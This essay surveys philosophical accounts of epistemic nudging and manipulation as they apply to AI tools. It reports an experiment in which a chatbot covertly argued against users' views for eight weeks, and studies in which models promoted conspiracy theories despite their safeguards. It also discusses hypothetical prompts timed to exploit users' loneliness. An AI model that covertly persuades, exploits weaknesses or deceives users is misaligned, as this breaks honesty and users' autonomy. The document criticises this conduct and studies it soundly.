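Neil Levy argues that nudges usually influence people by giving them reasons, even if people don't consciously notice, rather than by working around reason. If an employer makes a pension plan the default, employees can reasonably take that as a recommendation. A correction works better when it comes from a news outlet whose own side it embarrasses, and it is sensible to give it more weight.

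Grundmann objects that people often stick with a default because changing it is a nuisance, not because they have taken it as advice. Grundmann also denies that other people's behaviour is a reason to copy it. That goes too far, since what other people think is often good evidence. For example, when Butler and colleagues told participants that most Americans value accurate sharing, some may have sensibly treated that as information about what others expect of them.

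Piedrahita and Vermaire (2025) avoid both extremes in *Nudging for judging that p*. On their account, an epistemic nudge changes a person's circumstances in a way that makes a belief more likely. The person can still revise the belief, but the strength of the reasons the nudge supplies doesn't explain its effect. For example, a campaign advert might feature a much-loved actor. The actor's support may be weak evidence for the candidate, but the campaign hopes that a familiar voice will move voters much more than that evidence warrants.

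This is probably the most useful test for AI tools, because it concerns whether a message's influence is proportionate to its evidence. A chatbot's warm tone is a nudge if it makes people accept a claim that the evidence barely supports, whereas a note giving a photograph's correct date is not a nudge if readers change their minds because of the date. The same text can contain both evidence and a warm tone, so researchers would have to vary them separately to see which one changed readers' minds.

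Piedrahita and Vermaire doubt that Mia knows anything. They compare her to a juror who convicts a guilty defendant out of racial prejudice that the prosecutors exploited. The juror doesn't gain knowledge just because these prosecutors appeal to prejudice only when the defendant is guilty.

They describe another way a nudge can help, which they call an enabling nudge. Suppose you have good evidence for a claim, but something irrelevant is about to distract you. If someone removes the distraction and you then judge the evidence properly, the nudge has helped you know something without supplying the reason for your belief. An enabling nudge can still be patronising or deprive people of practice, but it reduces irrationality instead of exploiting it. If Pennycook and Rand are right about inattention, accuracy prompts are a good example.

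#### Two conditions for a justified nudge

The philosopher Kengo Miyazono accepts that nudged beliefs are often irrational, but argues that a nudge can be justified if it meets two conditions:

P(true belief | nudge) > P(true belief | no nudge)

P(irrational belief | nudge) ≤ P(irrational belief | no nudge)

The nudge must make a true belief more likely without making an irrational one more likely. For example, a health agency could say that 999 people in 1,000 have no severe side effects from a vaccine, or that one in 1,000 does. The facts are the same, but the first version makes the vaccine sound safer. If every way of presenting the risk influences people, choosing the more reassuring version needn't make them less rational than another version would. We would need experiments to find out whether it makes their beliefs more accurate.

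Koralus (2025) points out in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* that large framing effects are hard to find, and that many wordings of the same choice produce roughly the same answers. A writer who could have used a neutral wording can't meet the second condition by saying that some influence was inevitable.

There is also a moral objection. The fact that people can't avoid all irrational influence doesn't entitle anyone to use it deliberately. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, passengers on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into one another, but that doesn't entitle one of them to push a rival for a job out of the door on purpose. Miyazono can fairly reply that the conditions concern the quality of the resulting belief, which doesn't depend on whether the influence was deliberate. But then a nudge could meet both conditions and still be disrespectful.

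### The case against steering beliefs for people's own good

So far the debate has mostly considered one belief at a time. Joshi (2025) argues in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers* that correcting one belief can distort others. The paper is mainly about experts who withhold evidence because they expect the public to misread it.

Joshi illustrates the problem with a murder mystery. Mustard knows that Wadsworth killed Green, who had discovered Wadsworth's insurance fraud. Mustard wants Peacock to believe this too, but expects her to suspect Green's former wife, Scarlett, because of their bitter divorce. So he doesn't mention that somebody saw Scarlett leaving the mansion that evening. Peacock correctly concludes that Wadsworth did it. But unlike Mustard, she knows that Scarlett works in insurance and has gambling debts. If he had told her about the sighting, she would have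 realised that Scarlett was involved in the fraud.

The argument assumes that what a person should believe depends on all their evidence together, and that someone who withholds a fact rarely knows what other evidence the person has. So even an expert who is right about one claim may, by withholding a fact, cause errors about another. For example, an AI health assistant could leave out a rare side effect because the user tends to overreact to small risks. The user might correctly conclude that the medicine is safe enough to take, but later not recognise the symptoms of the side effect.

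Experts in one field also face a dilemma when deciding whether to withhold a fact. They can consider only their own subject and be unable to foresee the effect on people's beliefs about other subjects, or they can try to foresee it and have to make judgements outside their expertise. In Joshi's example, an expert persuades a sceptic that climate change is serious by emphasising new green jobs, but the sceptic may also conclude that dealing with it will cost almost nothing.

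One objection is that side effects on other beliefs could be good as well as bad. Joshi replies that people are generally competent at seeing where evidence points, so taking evidence away should do more harm than good on average. Joshi also thinks people are responsible for the harm they cause even if they also do some good. For example, an artist who pollutes a lake while painting a beautiful mural can't excuse the pollution by pointing to the mural.

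A language model draws on many fields, so it may be better than a specialist at predicting effects on a person's other beliefs. But it lacks information about what evidence each user has unless the user provides it or the system keeps a detailed profile. A profile might reduce the risk of misleading someone by omission, but it would also make that person easier to manipulate.

Joshi's argument is compatible with interventions that add information, and it supports one use of them. Joshi recommends telling people that researchers have already taken a misleading piece of evidence into account, rather than hiding it, and a context note can do this. The risk of manipulation returns when an AI summarises a subject and decides what to leave out. Joshi suggests that experts give a representative summary and keep the rest accessible, but admits that some cases are unclear, such as a report that mentions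 an awkward finding only in footnote 38.

#### Nudging by AI at a large scale

Koralus worries instead about what happens when AI systems are involved in most of people's decisions. Every nudge is based on some view of how the world works. Science and markets correct such views because many people try different things and learn from the results. If one centrally controlled AI guides millions of people, they are less likely to try the options it rules out, so neither they nor the AI will learn when it is wrong. A nudge that is right today could therefore do harm later by making people less able to adapt.

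Personalisation makes this harder to correct. Everyone can see a warning label on a sugary drink and argue about whether it should be there. If an AI shows each person something different, people have no shared experience to argue about. Koralus thinks a general notice that an AI "may contain nudges in the public interest" would be as useless as most cookie banners.

Sunstein's standard reply is that some design always influences people's choices, so the only question is whether to design well. Koralus answers that this confuses an unplanned environment with a designed one. Every old town has a layout, for instance, but that doesn't show that urban planning was inevitable.

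Koralus proposes instead an AI that works like a good philosophy tutor, making sure people consider the important questions without pushing them towards a conclusion. In this view, a judgement is a person's own if it would survive the relevant questions. For example, someone in a hurry might order the most popular dish on a delivery app because they are afraid of missing out. They probably wouldn't stand by that reason if they thought about it, so the app's "most popular" banner has weakened their control over the choice.

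Koralus concedes that questions can also manipulate people, and therefore requires the AI itself to seek the truth. But somebody has to decide which questions are relevant. Koralus would leave this to communities that people choose to join, and would let users own and control their AI. That would spread the power more widely, though some people would surely choose communities that avoid uncomfortable questions. The evidence on reflective AI suggests that questions also do little for someone who lacks a fact. An AI can respect people's independence and still tell them the date of a photograph, as long as it shows them how to check.

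### Four cases

The table applies the three main definitions of manipulation to four possible interventions.

| Intervention | Does it bypass reason? | Is it hidden? | Does it exploit a weakness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible accuracy reminder | No, if it only redirects attention | No | No |
| Sourced note | No | No, except for what the writer left out | No |
| Prompt timed by a private profile of the user | Probably not | Yes, the reason for its timing | It depends on what the timing targets |
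| Chatbot that covertly argues a side | Not if its arguments are sound | Yes | Yes, if the user's trust counts as a weakness |

The visible reminder isn't manipulation under any of the definitions, but that is partly because of an assumption about how it works. If people share less false news because they have remembered that they care about accuracy, the reminder helps them act on their own reasons, but if they only want to please whoever is watching, it works more like social pressure. Whether the reminder is manipulative therefore depends partly on experimental evidence about why people respond to it.

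A note that cites its sources is the easiest intervention to defend, since readers can check the evidence. But it can still mislead them by citing only some of the evidence. For example, a note could cite an accurate crime figure from an unusual year, and readers would have no sign that anything was missing.

The timed prompt is the first case where the definitions conflict. It might read only "Is this accurate?", which nobody would call deceptive. But the user can't see that the system chose the moment by studying their browsing or mood, so the influence is partly hidden. Whether it exploits a weakness depends on the timing rule. A prompt shown when someone is scrolling too fast to think compensates for inattention, while one shown when someone is lonely, because lonely people are more compliant, takes advantage of them. The two prompts could look identical, so an outsider would have to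 inspect the timing rule to tell them apart.

Using a private profile may not make reminders much more effective. Argyle et al. (2025) found little evidence that tailoring AI messages to individuals made them much more persuasive than a single generic message. They tested persuasive messages, not the timing of reminders, but a platform that wants to use private profiles should at least have to show that reminders based on them work better than a reminder everyone can see.

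The covert chatbot produces the sharpest disagreement. If it uses only true facts and valid arguments, it doesn't bypass reason, and users may learn something from it. But it hides that it has a side, so users don't examine its arguments as they would a campaigner's. They may also not notice that it leaves out the strongest evidence against its position. This suggests that influence can be manipulative without bypassing reason.

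### What eight weeks of covert argument achieved

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested such a chatbot. They built a chatbot platform and recruited 3,160 people to use it. For the first four weeks, the chatbot did not try to persuade participants, so that they would get used to it and trust it. For the next eight weeks, some participants kept the ordinary chatbot. The others, chosen at random, got one instructed to argue against their existing view on universal basic income (regular payments from the state to everyone). It did so only when the subject could come up without arousing suspicion, such as in a conversation about the economy.

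At the end, the researchers randomly assigned some of the people who had used the ordinary chatbot to a single conversation openly meant to change their minds on the same issue. Everyone else talked about something unrelated.

Eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a small but statistically significant effect. The single open conversation shifted it by 0.36, about ten times as much. The covert effect was small even though the researchers had chosen basic income because they expected people's views on it to be relatively easy to change.

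The comparison probably overstates the open conversation's advantage, since the researchers measured its effect in the same survey, before it could fade. The covert chatbot also had to wait for a suitable topic to come up, so some participants may have heard few of its arguments. Still, the result suggests that hiding an attempt to persuade also limits it, because a chatbot can't argue for long without raising suspicion. Velez and colleagues conclude that an AI company would have to persuade people openly to have much effect, which regulators and customers would notice more easily.

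This is some evidence against Koralus's fear that AI could invisibly shape what a whole society thinks. But the experiment covered one issue for eight weeks, and Koralus is concerned with systems that guide people in most areas of life for years.

#### Why a small effect can still be wrong

A small effect doesn't make covert persuasion acceptable. Someone who secretly reads your letters has wronged you even if they find nothing interesting. Whether or not it succeeded, the chatbot was working to change the views of users who thought they were talking to an ordinary assistant. The open conversation changed people's minds much more, but that doesn't make it manipulative, because they could see its purpose.

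Noggle's account fits this well because it treats manipulation as an attempt. The size of the effect matters more on Graff's view, because a method that barely influences anyone poses less risk to their autonomy. But a small average effect can hide larger effects on a few people. A small shift in votes could also decide a close referendum, although a shift in survey answers may not lead to a shift in votes.

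The experiment also makes it harder to defend covert persuasion as education. The chatbot argued against whatever each person already thought, which pushed supporters and opponents of basic income in opposite directions. So it wasn't guiding everyone towards the truth, and the resulting beliefs wouldn't count as knowledge even under Grundmann's generous theory.

How people feel about such methods is a separate question. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) points out that most research on AI persuasion measures whether attitudes change but not whether people consider the practice legitimate. A campaign could persuade some voters and lose the trust of many others when they learned of its methods.

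### What the law and company rules forbid

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, again only if they distort behaviour and cause or risk significant harm.

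The ban on manipulative techniques applies if a system is meant to distort people's behaviour or has that effect, so regulators don't always have to prove intent. This partly answers Graff's concern. But the requirement of significant harm leaves a large gap. A chatbot that covertly shifted opinions on basic income as slightly as the one in the experiment would probably be legal under Article 5, because it would be hard to show that any particular user had made a harmful decision as a result. Tiredness and loneliness aren't on the list of vulnerabilities, so a prompt timed to exploit them might also escape the ban.

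AI companies' own rules are broader in some ways, because they don't require proof of harm. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, says in its 2025 versions that they must not steer users in pursuit of their own agenda. Its examples include psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts and selective emphasis. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's similar document, its constitution for Claude models, tells Claude to influence beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. Claude should not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases, and should treat it as a warning sign if it would be uncomfortable telling people how it is influencing them.

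Anthropic's rules therefore draw on all three definitions of manipulation. But a model may not follow its developer's rules. Across four experiments with 3,996 Americans, Costello and colleagues asked several leading models to argue either for or against conspiracy theories. When allowed to lie, most of the models could both raise and lower belief in a theory, despite their standard safeguards. One model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote the theories, which suggests that developers can prevent this.

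### Who decides what counts as accurate

An accuracy reminder leaves this decision to the user. Every other kind of intervention gives part of it to someone else, such as the raters who approve a context note, the platform that sets the threshold for a flag, or the developer who trains a chatbot. That power can also be concentrated without users seeing it, as when X runs both the notes programme and the AI accounts that write most of its notes.

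In experiments by Costello and colleagues, participants trusted AI more, and found it more informative, after it had argued for a conspiracy theory than after it had argued against one. Users' trust is therefore a poor check on whoever gives the AI its instructions. Telling a model to use only accurate information was a much better safeguard, making it far less able to promote conspiracy theories.

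Such a rule works best for claims that evidence can settle. A model can check whether a photograph is from 2015, but not whether a country should have a basic income. Even for factual claims, a developer has to choose the model's sources, and the model can mislead people by citing accurate facts selectively. The developer could reduce these risks by publishing those sources, letting outsiders test the model on claims that favour each political side, and correcting mistakes in public. It should also label policy arguments as arguments, because calling one side "accurate" would hide a political choice.

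### What disclosure, consent and an off switch can fix

The obvious remedy for hidden influence is to disclose it, and doing so may not make honest persuasion much less effective. In the conspiracy experiments described earlier, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them didn't clearly reduce its effect. A company that thinks its arguments are good therefore has little excuse for hiding that it is trying to persuade people.

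A label that says only "AI" is not enough. In experiments described in Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, people were more receptive to an opposing view when they thought the message came from an AI rather than a person. That might reduce hostility between parties, but it also means that an "AI" label could make people less wary. Users need to know what the system is designed to achieve, who set that goal and, for a timed prompt, why it has appeared now. Even full disclosure doesn't make it acceptable to exploit a weakness, since people can know that an app is playing on their loneliness and still respond to it.

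Consent can change whether the timed prompt is manipulative. A user who asks for a reminder whenever they are about to post late at night is using the profile for their own purposes. Agreeing to pages of terms that mention "personalised experiences" isn't the same, because the user learns almost nothing from them about what will happen. Consent that a company obtains through manipulation is also widely thought to be invalid.

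An off switch protects people who know about an influence and want to avoid it, but users of a covert chatbot have no reason to look for one. Many people also keep whatever setting they start with, so leaving a feature on is weak evidence that they approve of it. And switching off a chatbot doesn't undo the changes it has already made to people's beliefs. For that, people need to hear what it told them and why it was wrong. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, later corrections reversed the effect of the AI's arguments for conspiracy theories, so a company that discovers its chatbot has been misleading people should send them a correction as well as fix the chatbot.
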